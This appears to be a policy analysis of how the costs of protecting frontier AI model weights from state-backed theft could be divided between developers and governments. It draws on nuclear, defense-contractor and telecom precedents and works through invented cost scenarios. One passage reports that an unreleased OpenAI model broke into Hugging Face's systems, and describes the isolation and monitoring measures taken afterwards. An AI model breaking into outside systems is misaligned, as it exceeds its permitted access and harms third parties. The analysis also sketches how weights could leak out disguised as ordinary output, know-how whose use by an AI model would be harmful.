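| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

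A promise to defend against "states" could therefore mean SL4 or SL5, and an SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. It urged developers to start early on the slowest parts, such as isolated research networks, special hardware to hold the weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave a data center.

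Limits on outgoing data work because a model's weights are much larger than the answers it produces. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the equipment at the edge of the data center lets out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief using the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy them. Models produce text in word fragments called tokens, which take up about 4 bytes each, so the same allowance would carry 2.5 billion tokens of legitimate text a day, which is plenty for a research team.

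A popular product might need 500 times as much. A thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers could then get the whole file out in about ten hours. Brundage suggests letting out only approved kinds of data, up to a set volume, and reviewing anything unusual. CSET thinks it is technically difficult to protect a model that many untrusted people are using, so it expects that even creating the option of defending some models against states could take years.

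### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Nobody has published a reliable cost estimate for either level. RAND's report did not estimate what its levels would cost, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what it would have to spend to reach SL4.

IFP estimates that the government would need "tens of billions" of dollars to build full-scale data centers at SL5. It gives no breakdown, and the figure seems to include the buildings and chips, which a developer would have to buy anyway, so the added cost of security could be much smaller.

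Brundage argues that security burdens companies mainly by slowing them down, which may matter more than the money they spend on it. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can help improve the model, and if teams can't discuss each other's work, they may miss mistakes. Staff who dislike the restrictions can join a nearby competitor.

Security rules that delay a product could postpone sales worth far more than the cost of guards, as a hypothetical example shows. A data center with 40 guard posts would need about 200 armed officers, who would cost $24 million a year at the $120,000 per officer used earlier. If new security rules caused a three-month delay to a product that earns $500 million a month, they would postpone $1.5 billion in sales, and some of those customers might go to a rival.

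OpenAI has published some evidence that security work delays research. In July 2026 one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, preliminary tests suggested that another model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then isolated its research systems from the internet and from one another, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra projects still had to be moved to more secure systems.

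OpenAI also began monitoring its models much more closely. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so it would add about $20 million to a project that spends $100 million on that work's computing.

These measures were meant to contain OpenAI's own models, so what they cost does not show how much a company would have to spend to stop a foreign government. Some would still hinder a government's hackers, because a hacker who breaks into an isolated system has a harder time reaching the next. Monitoring the models' every action adds a cost unrelated to spying, since a company that did not consider its own models a risk would not need to do it.

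Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of goals, described a prototype to test how the company's main work would run under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the internet. Anthropic planned to complete an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by May 15, 2026. In early May it moved the deadline to September 30 so that the people involved could work on more immediate improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

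By October 19, Anthropic had built test environments and was measuring how much they slowed the work. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had done little on the corresponding physical security. The October update gives no figure for spending or lost productivity, although Anthropic could probably estimate these better than any outsider.

Time may be the tighter limit. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. IFP's plan to develop the tools for SL5 would take two to three years, and Anthropic aims to make a broad set of security improvements by July 1, 2027.

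### What developers promise

All of the large developers have published safety policies, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. In 2025, the security commitments in the policies of Google, Meta and xAI ranged from a specific RAND security level to a general statement of intent.

| Developer | Policy | What it covers on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Keeps protections designed for non-state attackers, and recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry when models become more dangerous |
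| OpenAI | April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | Safeguards that depend on how dangerous the model is |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | SL2 for models that greatly help with mass-casualty attacks, and about SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research |
| Meta | 2025 | Protection of its most dangerous models as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | 2025 | Protection against theft by a motivated non-state actor |

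Under xAI's wording, the company had no duty to stop a foreign intelligence service. Meta's qualification resembles the "reasonable" test for reactor guards, but Meta itself decided what was practicable. IFP criticized Google DeepMind because SL2 would not stop criminal gangs or insiders, let alone a state. Google DeepMind had pointed out that one developer's security does less good if other developers' models are easy to steal.

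OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". The Critical requirement matters more for theft, because a spy can copy a model that has never been released. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

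*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, faulted OpenAI for not explaining which attackers it planned to withstand. The critique also called for results from outside tests and at least a plan for being able to reach SL5. OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and the new version could address these criticisms.

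### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic has written the most about state attackers, and its policy has become less binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

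Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, whose security part an earlier version of the policy described as a high level of protection against "non-state attackers". It recommends stronger security for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists who can design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The company thinks that any developer with either kind of model would probably need security roughly in line with SL4, but that Anthropic cannot commit to this alone.

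Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its security while others continued, it would lose its influence and the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This problem is real, and the same competition discourages firms from spending on security in general. But every other developer can make the same argument, so a promise that depends on it protects the weights only if the others improve their security too. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all relevant developers.

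In the meantime, it has made commitments that depend on competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no one else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match those protections, delaying development if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable or lower, but will not necessarily delay development to do so.

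Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. If that still holds, Anthropic will rarely have a lead long enough to trigger the first commitment. The second requires strong evidence about rivals' defenses, which rivals have good reason to keep secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to tell whether a commitment applies, and says it may pause in other cases too.

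The recommendation also depends on foreign governments. Anthropic would set security high enough to stop the strongest likely attackers outside a credible international or industry-wide safety regime. Developers and governments inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats, so a mutually verifiable agreement with China would reduce the security Anthropic thinks developers need to buy. Without such an agreement, SL4 might not be enough, because a state could mount a top-priority operation.

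Another gap is sophisticated insiders, including employees compromised by a foreign state, whom Anthropic excluded from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. Anthropic argued that the main danger from models under that standard was misuse by large numbers of people, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument is good for terrorists who want help with a weapon but much weaker for a foreign government that wants the model itself, since one employee may be enough. For models that automate research, Anthropic's industry recommendation covers insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive.

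### What the government supplies today

Federal agencies mostly help with testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, evaluates whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with the national laboratories on tests that use classified data about chemical and biological weapons. The government pays for expertise that no company could buy, but these tests measure what a model can do and don't check whether its weights are easy to steal.

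Federal help with defense is more limited. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a program for sharing information with companies, has run exercises for cyberattacks involving AI. Agencies can warn a developer about a foreign hacking group, but some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would reveal how they obtained it. CSET points out that agencies could still share what they have learned from running their own secure sites.

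A security clearance lets an employee receive classified warnings. The government pays for the background investigations of cleared contractors' staff, and could do the same for AI developers that need access to classified information. But Brundage considers it impossible to require clearances for everyone at a developer, because so many important researchers are not US citizens.

The government also buys AI, and could pay for some security through the price it pays. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts were for developing military and other national security uses of AI, and created no separate security fund. If a developer earned the full $200 million over two years and put 5 percent of it toward shared security costs, that would be $5 million a year. Early in 2026 the department and Anthropic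 had a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, so a developer can lose this money for reasons unrelated to security.

Congress has dealt with AI security largely through defense purchasing. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Defense Department to develop physical and cyber security standards for the AI it acquires, including trained weights, and to apply them through its contracts. Congress wanted the standards to build on existing programs such as CMMC, the certification program for defense suppliers. An authorization act does not itself provide money, so a developer would have to recover the cost through its prices. The standards would not apply to companies that do not sell to the Defense Department.

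In July 2025 the Department of Energy named four of its sites for private AI data centers and power projects, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Both sites already have guards because of their nuclear work, so a developer might save money on physical security by building there. But private companies were to finance the data centers, and guards do not protect model weights from hackers.

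Outside defense, the law imposes security duties without funding them. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. A developer can comply by describing defenses that would not stop a state attacker. The European Union's AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. According to GovAI, the companies' own safety policies provided a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act.

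### Proposals for public money

IFP made the most ambitious proposal in 2025, that the government develop the tools for SL5 before anyone decides which models need them. The White House would coordinate the work, and agencies would fund research on software with fewer flaws and hardware that resists tampering. The Defense Department's research agency, for example, would look for ways to rewrite weak parts of existing programs without changing what they do.

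The Defense or Energy Department would then build pilot sites, which would be small because they would run finished models but not train large new ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. If the pilots worked, the government would build and own the full-scale SL5 data centers, and private partners would help run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

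Public funding is easiest to justify for the early stages of IFP's proposal, because research that helps every developer is a public good and no single company has much reason to pay for tools its rivals would also use. A pilot would also produce cost figures, which nobody has now. Government ownership at full scale is harder to justify because, unless the government charged rent, taxpayers would be buying data centers for models that earn money for private shareholders. IFP leaves open whether companies would be required to use the tools, given incentives to use them, or left to adopt them voluntarily.

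CSET's proposal is much smaller. It wants agencies to share intelligence and security expertise, and the government's research agencies to fund work that would make strong security more feasible, such as open-source software that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. It also thinks CAISI needs enough money and staff to keep testing models. CSET says its measures are relatively cheap and in many cases possible under existing powers, and argues that companies shouldn't have to do what the government does better. These measures would reduce developers' costs slightly, but developers would still buy and run the defenses.

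Feldman, Xiao and Dagher go further than CSET and would make the government responsible for the leading developers' security. AI companies have also asked for help, and CSET quotes their calls for President Trump to confront state-sponsored "industrial espionage" and to make it easier to work with the national security agencies. The companies have an interest in free help, but that does not make the threat less serious.

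### Four ways to govern AI security

Mitch and colleagues compared four arrangements, drawing on expert interviews, earlier research and seven existing security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They used their judgment to rate the security each arrangement would achieve and the burden it would place on industry. The last column below is an inference from how each arrangement would work.

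| Arrangement | Security | Burden on industry | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards for high-risk developers | High, with goals for stopping states | Steepest | Developers, with federal staff paid for inspections and test attacks |
| Approval to sell AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Developers, with some recovery through federal prices |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Low | Developers |
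| Self-regulation with federal help | Low | None imposed | Developers for what they choose, taxpayers for the help |

The first arrangement would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models, submit security plans and undergo inspections, and the government could fine them or suspend their operations. The same rules would apply to every high-risk developer in the country, so a company that complied would not fall behind its domestic rivals, though it might fall behind foreign ones. The paper also warns that strict requirements could create barriers for small firms.

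A system based on federal purchasing would extend the existing program for approving cloud services, but developers could stay out of it. If the government required defenses against state attackers, a developer that makes only a small share of its sales to the government might decide that those sales were not worth the expense. The government would then have to lower its requirements or pay much more.

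Industry certification would have the advantage of rules written by people who know how AI development works. But companies would join voluntarily, so the consortium would have a reason to keep the rules lenient. The paper concludes that self-regulation would impose no burden and so would not risk stifling innovation, but would leave security to market forces, which are a poor guide because of the externality problem.

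In the table, the arrangements most likely to stop a state attacker also cost developers the most. Public money could weaken that link, since a grant toward mandatory defenses would reduce developers' costs without changing the security requirement.

### Whether the security is worth its cost

Some people in the field, whom Brundage calls "security doomers", think SL5 isn't worth buying at any price developers could afford. They believe sophisticated states will get in anyway, or that keeping them out would slow AI research too much to be worth it. Brundage disagrees but considers their view reasonable.

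Their best evidence is past security failures. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management, and Stuxnet reached Iran's heavily protected enrichment plant. They can also point out that a state can obtain similar abilities without stealing the weights. It can question a model repeatedly and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation, or recruit a researcher who remembers how the original was built. If these methods work nearly as well as theft, spending heavily to secure the weights protects little.

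Brundage replies that developers should concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models, because he expects protecting most algorithmic secrets to be too costly. Weights are large, few people need direct access to them, and employees and customers can do almost everything they need through a controlled connection. He compares the weights to the most valuable keys in internet encryption, which companies protect successfully even though billions of people rely on them. He also doubts that distillation is always a good substitute for the weights.

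The comparison with encryption is encouraging but imperfect, because a key is tiny and does one simple job inside a special device, while a model's weights are spread over many chips that produce large amounts of data. Brundage concedes that the chip features that would keep weights encrypted during use were not ready for models of that size. He wants public and charitable funding for these features, tax credits or other incentives for chip makers, and a government promise to consider the features when it awards contracts.

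His position on cost lies between leaving everything to developers and building government data centers. Developers would pay for their own defenses, and the public would pay to make those defenses cheaper. This also partly answers people who think security would slow developers too much. He notes that most single measures slow a company far less than the 50 percent he considers untenable, and nobody knows how small the slowdown from the strictest ones could become. If research showed that SL5 still halved a developer's pace, their objection would be much stronger.

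### What developers can afford

The developers differ greatly in their ability to pay. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported revenue of more than $400 billion for 2025, and Meta reported about $201 billion. Both are very profitable. If one developer had to spend $20 billion over ten years, at the low end of IFP's "tens of billions", the annual $2 billion would be about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue and 1 percent of Meta's.

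OpenAI and Anthropic don't have a large older business to draw on, and press reports indicate that both were still losing money in 2025. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the same $2 billion a year would be 10 percent of revenue. If the company had no profit, it would have to raise the money from investors, charge its customers more or buy fewer chips. If its revenue grew quickly to $50 billion, the share would fall to 4 percent.

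Fixed security costs are therefore hardest on smaller developers, as they are on small defense suppliers. Anthropic's policy asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs when deciding which companies must prove their systems are safe. That makes sense while smaller developers' models are much weaker than the leading ones. But a foreign government would have just as much reason to steal an equally capable model from a small company, which would have less money to protect it.

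## What the precedents imply for sharing AI security costs

A hypothetical AI developer shows how differently the precedents would divide the same security bill. The company spends $40 billion a year, 5 percent of it on work for the federal government. Keeping out criminals and less capable states costs it $1.0 billion a year, and keeping out the strongest states would cost another $1.5 billion a year. These figures are invented because nobody has published reliable ones, and the way each precedent would divide the costs is inferred from rules written for other industries.

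### One developer under four arrangements

Under a rule like the one for reactors, the developer would pay the $1.0 billion and have no duty to do more. The other $1.5 billion would go unspent. If a strong state then stole the developer's model, whoever the theft harmed would bear the loss.

The government could instead require both kinds of protection and pay for them as it pays defense contractors. Federal work accounts for 5 percent of the company's costs, so the government would cover $125 million of the $2.5 billion. The company and its private customers would pay the remaining $2.375 billion, split according to how much the company could raise its prices. The $125 million assumes that all the federal work is on cost-reimbursement contracts, so the government's share could be lower.

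Congress could also appropriate money for the extra protection, as it did for phone carriers. $600 million a year would reimburse 40 percent of the $1.5 billion, and the company would pay the remaining $0.9 billion on top of the basic $1.0 billion.

The government would pay the whole $1.5 billion if it moved the most sensitive work to a site it owned. The company would still pay $1.0 billion to protect everything it kept elsewhere.

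| Arrangement | Developer and its private customers pay | Taxpayers pay | Protection against the strongest states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor rule | $1.0bn | Nothing | None |
| Contractor rule | $2.375bn | $0.125bn | Yes, because the government requires it |
| $600m appropriation | $1.9bn | $0.6bn | Only if the developer spends the other $0.9bn |
| Government-owned site | $1.0bn | $1.5bn | Yes, for whatever is at the site |

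Each row shows a single way of paying. In the other three cases, the developer could in practice also recover about $50 million of its basic costs through its federal work.

The appropriation would probably work less well in practice than it appears to in the table. Carriers replaced their equipment once, but guards and monitoring cost money every year, so Congress would have to appropriate the $600 million annually. Other developers would also apply. If three companies with the same costs shared the money, their claims would total $4.5 billion and each would get $200 million, or 13 percent of its claim.

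### How much the federal share matters

Only the contractor rule depends on how much the developer sells to the government.

| Federal share of the developer's costs | Government pays, of $2.5bn | Left with the developer and its private customers | Part of that for the extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $0.006bn | $2.494bn | $1.496bn |
| 5% | $0.125bn | $2.375bn | $1.425bn |
| 25% | $0.625bn | $1.875bn | $1.125bn |
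| 50% | $1.25bn | $1.25bn | $0.75bn |
| 80% | $2.0bn | $0.5bn | $0.3bn |

The top row may be the most realistic. A company that earned the full $200 million from one of the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts over two years would have $100 million a year in federal work. That is 0.25 percent of a $40 billion cost base, so the company would recover about $6 million. It would need a federal share of 24 percent to get as much from its contracts as from the $600 million appropriation.

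A company that does a larger share of its business with the government is also more likely to buy the extra protection without being forced to. Suppose a theft would cost the country $50 billion, including $5 billion to the company, and the extra protection cuts the chance of a theft from 10 percent a year to 4 percent. The country then avoids an expected loss of $3 billion a year, of which the company's part is $0.3 billion. If the protection costs $1.5 billion a year, it is worth twice its price to the country, but the company would choose it only if somebody else paid at least $1.2 billion, or 80 percent. Some defense firms do 80 percent of their business with the government. A developer with a 5 percent share would refuse, and it would refuse the $600 million as well. In this case the country gets the protection only if the government requires it or pays for most of it.

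If the protection worked less well and cut the yearly chance only from 10 percent to 8, it would save the country $1 billion but cost $1.5 billion, so it would not be worth buying.

Experts disagree widely about how well such measures would work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, quotes RAND's summary of its own survey. Some experts thought SL3, RAND's benchmark for stopping criminal gangs, would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states' top operations. If either group is right, the $1.5 billion buys nothing, because either the basic protection is already enough or no protection would be.

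### Why the reactor rule fits theft badly

Several writers compare AI developers with nuclear operators. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) describes developers working toward the most advanced AI as more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories than ordinary companies, and concludes that the government should do far more to protect them. But the government excused reactor owners from defending against foreign enemies, so the comparison alone does not support his conclusion. The argument also depends on which features the two industries share.

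Paul Siegel feared that Cuban aircraft would bomb Turkey Point. Such an attack would have been an act of war, and the United States keeps armed forces to deter and respond to those. A government that steals an AI model does so in peacetime, expects no military response, and may do it again the next year.

Reactor owners have experienced this kind of attack too. According to the Internet Security Alliance's *The Nuclear-Cyber Convergence*, officers of Russia's Federal Security Service broke into the business network of Wolf Creek, a nuclear plant operator in Kansas, during a hacking campaign from 2012 to 2017. The Justice Department unsealed charges against three of them in March 2022, five years after the campaign ended. Arnold complains that in trade secret cases, too, the government catches spies after they have got in.

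In 2009, the NRC required plant owners to protect their safety systems from hackers, whoever the hackers worked for. For theft over a network, that rule is a closer nuclear precedent than the 1967 exemption. The exemption still makes sense for a missile fired at a data center, which no developer could stop. It makes less sense for cheap sabotage. Arnold cites a 2025 Gladstone AI report that describes attacks able to paralyze a data center for less than $20,000, which an attacker could afford without government backing.

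Model weights are also much easier to steal than nuclear fuel because they fit on a portable drive. In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exempted the Catawba plant from some anti-theft rules for four test fuel assemblies, although they contained plutonium. Each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and a thief would have needed a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon.

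Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so unlike a theft of nuclear fuel, it creates no gap in an inventory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That may mean nobody had stolen any, or that nobody had noticed or admitted a theft.

The reactor industry's shared insurance covers a visible release of radiation that harms people nearby. A stolen model might do its harm years later, in a war or through a weapon that nobody can trace to it. Victims could not easily show that the theft had caused their loss, so insurance could not replace security that prevents the theft.

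The AEC's argument that the whole nation shares the risk applies better to AI than it did to reactors, because a stolen model could do harm anywhere in the country. This is a good reason to pay for protection with taxes, but not a reason to go without it.

### Why the contractor rule covers so little

The government protects nuclear reactors, is the main buyer for defense contractors and is a minor customer of AI developers. It can impose strict terms on a contractor that depends on its business. Mitch and colleagues point out that a firm that doesn't rely on government contracts may decline classified work if the requirements are too burdensome.

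The hypothetical developer would very likely decline a federal contract that required the extra protection. Its federal work costs $2 billion a year and earns a 10 percent profit of $200 million, while the protection would cost it $1.425 billion a year that it could not recover. To keep it as a supplier, the government would have to add more than $1.2 billion a year to a bill of about $2.2 billion.

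Classified information and model weights also have different owners. The rules for classified information let the government safely share its own secrets with private firms, and Mitch and colleagues distinguish them from rules that correct a market failure. Contractors accept the rules to get access to those secrets. An AI developer owns its weights and needs no permission to have them, so the government can withhold only its business as a customer.

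Separating government work from commercial work, as some defense firms do, would do little to protect a model's weights. A developer could guard a copy of its model for federal agencies, but the same weights would run in its commercial data centers, and a spy would go after the less protected copy. If the government paid $200 million a year to guard its own copy perfectly, it would protect officials' questions and the model's answers, but not the weights.

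The national laboratories offer a partial precedent for government-owned sites. The Trump administration has pushed them to work with frontier AI companies, and CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* predicts that closer cooperation will make intellectual property harder to steal. But the government wants nearly everything Los Alamos produces, while 95 percent of the invented developer's work is for other customers. A site that protected the weights fully would have to serve those customers too. Taxpayers would then be paying to guard a commercial business, and could reasonably charge it rent. If the rent covered half the cost of the guards and equipment, the company would pay $1.75 billion in total and the public $0.75 billion.

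The contractor system's accounting methods would still be useful, because any fund that reimbursed developers would need to decide whether a cost was reasonable, whether it belonged to the protected work, and whether the company had already charged it to someone else.

### Judging attackers by what they can do

The enemy-of-the-state rule depends partly on who the attacker is, whereas the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do. Judging by ability works better for theft over a network. If someone uses a stolen administrator password to copy a model, investigators may need years to tell whether it was a criminal gang or an intelligence service, because the two might leave much the same traces. If the law excused developers from stopping foreign governments, nobody could say at the time whether a developer had failed in its duty, and developers would have a reason to blame a foreign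 government after every breach.

A test based on the attacker's identity would also excuse companies from too much of the cost. Part of the hypothetical developer's basic $1.0 billion goes toward stopping the less capable states. The company should pay for that part because these states use many of the same methods as criminals.

A test based on attackers' ability could use RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights. A rule could make developers responsible for defending against the 30 that weaker attackers can use, and the government responsible for helping with the eight that probably only strong states can. The division is rough because a developer can make some of the eight harder at little cost, and a strong state can also use the other 30 with more skill.

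The main difficulty is that attackers' abilities change. IFP expects AI itself to make less-resourced attackers stronger, so a method that only a leading intelligence service can use today may be available to a gang in two years. The duty would then grow, and so would the $1.0 billion. The NRC has reviewed the threat to nuclear plants with the intelligence agencies since 1979. An AI regulator would need to review the threat more often, and developers would need some notice because they cannot rebuild a data center in a month.

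### The case for public money

Most of the benefit of preventing a theft would go to people outside the company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that theft can endanger a developer's business and could also erase years of its country's technological advantage. In the invented case, the company gets a tenth of the benefit, so if those who benefit should pay in proportion, taxpayers would owe $1.35 billion of the $1.5 billion.

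The usual reply is that the government often makes owners pay when outsiders have the most to lose. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility, according to a federal figure that Mitch and colleagues cite. The government required the owners of those facilities to protect them against theft and sabotage under a program whose legal authority lapsed in 2023. The program shows that a large benefit to outsiders does not automatically entitle an owner to public money. But it was about terrorism, so it is weaker evidence about who should pay to stop a foreign government's best hackers.

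Supporters of public funding give competition as their second reason, because the extra protection would raise the hypothetical developer's costs by 3.75 percent. A rule that applied to every American developer would solve most of this problem without public money. The electricity industry tried voluntary standards first, but some companies did not follow them. The industry group that ran the standards asked Congress for the power to enforce them and got it in 2005. If foreign developers gained customers because of a rule on American developers, there would be some case for a subsidy to offset the difference in costs.

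The government also has tools that no company can buy. IFP proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA) run test attacks using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. IFP also wants agencies to release technology that makes hardware hard to tamper with, some of which the government has kept to itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer said that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers in testing models for dangerous abilities, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, argues that no single company can defend against weaknesses shared by many companies and much of the country's infrastructure.

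This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it supports help in kind more than it supports grants. A developer that needs a warning about a planted employee needs intelligence, which a grant would not supply. Such help has a drawback that budgets don't show, because an agency that reveals a software flaw to a developer may lose the chance to use it against a foreign government. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* suggests that the intelligence community and CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, should take the lead in exploring how to bring the highest levels of security within companies' reach.

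### The case against public money

The leading developers have a lot of money, and many taxpayers would object to paying for their protection. The invented company could pay its full bill of $2.5 billion, about 6 percent of its costs, if it had to. But being able to pay doesn't give it a reason to spend $1.5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.3 billion, so this argument supports requiring the spending more than leaving the decision to the company.

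One common argument for aid is that attackers outspend defenders, but it is weaker when the defender is wealthy. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, writes that nuclear operators spend tens of millions of dollars a year on cybersecurity while hostile states spend hundreds of millions. A leading AI developer could outspend many of its attackers. RAND put the largest operations at up to $1 billion over several years, less than half of what the invented company would spend in one year. Spending more does not guarantee success, because an attacker needs to find only one unprotected entrance.

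Critics can also appeal to the principle that whoever creates the risk should pay. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, goes further, proposing that developers get approval before training a highly capable model, since thieves can steal a model that nobody has yet used. A company that couldn't protect a model would not be allowed to train it. The developer would pay for all of the security, including guards, and would also bear the delay.

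Washington wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and a company that delayed a model for lack of security would set that goal back. If the government wants a model sooner than the company can afford to protect it, the government has a reason to pay part of the security costs the company can't cover. Charging the developer alone makes sense if the government doesn't care whether the model exists.

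A harder objection is that public money may pay for security that developers would have bought anyway. Suppose the hypothetical company receives $600 million for security with no further conditions. It could put the money toward the $1.0 billion it needs for basic security, spend the $600 million this frees on chips, and leave the country no safer. Paying only for protection above the basic level avoids this problem, but it requires knowing what the basic level is.

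The baseline for AI companies' security is not easy to establish. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts leading companies at roughly SL3, while *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. A company between SL2 and SL3 could present the cost of reaching SL3 as an extra expense. The baseline also changes over time, because fast-growing companies would have improved their security somewhat without any help.

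Government aid may come with government control. Arnold calls public spending on developers' security a "strategic co-investment", but for the most dangerous models he also wants government-audited data centers, federal clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Companies could lose researchers who cannot get clearances, and outside scientists could no longer check the work. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says government involvement is probably necessary but carries its own risks.

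However, developers that refuse the money might still face government control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a developer that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release has already conceded the main argument for state control. A bill that Gottheimer introduced with Representative Mike Lawler in November 2026 would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The president's order of June 2, by contrast, is voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. If Congress passes something like the bill, developers will face a good deal of control whether or not they accept money for security, which would give them more reason to ask for help in return.

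### Writing the developer's duty down

The arguments on both sides are easier to reconcile if the law treats the developer's basic protection separately from the extra protection. The design choices below are inferred from the precedents and tested on the invented company.

The developer needs its duty limited to a written list of attack methods it must be able to stop. Without one, it cannot price the work, and neither side can tell which costs qualify for public money. The list could start with the 30 methods that weaker attackers can use, and the developer would pay the full $1.0 billion for stopping them.

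The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected a fixed boundary between owners and the government, but a boundary can determine who buys security equipment without determining who responds to an attack. The NRC described one such boundary in its 2007 notice. The Department of Energy was legally responsible for Catawba's plutonium fuel on the road, and the utility became responsible when it took custody. An AI law could also assign responsibility by custody, making the developer responsible for model weights in its own data centers and the government responsible for any at a site it runs.

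### Keeping the threat apart from the bill

One office has to assess what strong attackers can do, and another has to decide how much of it developers must stop. The GAO criticized the NRC for collecting the industry's objections while NRC staff were still assessing the threat. An AI regulator could have the intelligence agencies finish their assessment first, without seeing estimates of what protection would cost. A separate body would then set the requirements for developers and publish a summary of the attacks it left out.

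Developers should have a say at the later stage, because they know which measures would break their systems. Mitch and colleagues found that consulting with companies makes rules more practical and companies more likely to accept them as legitimate. They also think the small number of frontier developers could allow more tailored rules. But a small group can also lobby more easily, since three companies that each stand to save $1.5 billion a year can afford to spend heavily on persuading one office. Publishing each developer's comments on cost would let outsiders see whether the final list of attacks reflected those comments.

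### Paying for what lies above the limit

If the law excuses the developer from paying the extra $1.5 billion, it should name an agency to provide or pay for that protection and give the agency a budget. The reactor rule did neither. Congress might reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth buying, but then it should say so openly.

Some of this money would have to come early. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Waiting can also cost more. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes this argument in its report on Chinese AI models, using the replacement of Huawei and ZTE equipment as evidence. Likewise, adding strong physical security to a finished data center usually costs more than including it in the original design.

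According to the same report, much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the agency with the budget should not spend all of it on guarding weights, because distillation does not require access to them.

Research and shared tools are easier to fund than yearly costs at each company. A fund for the yearly costs should have a budget based on audited estimates, so that developers are not promised full repayment and then given only 40 percent of it, as the carriers were.

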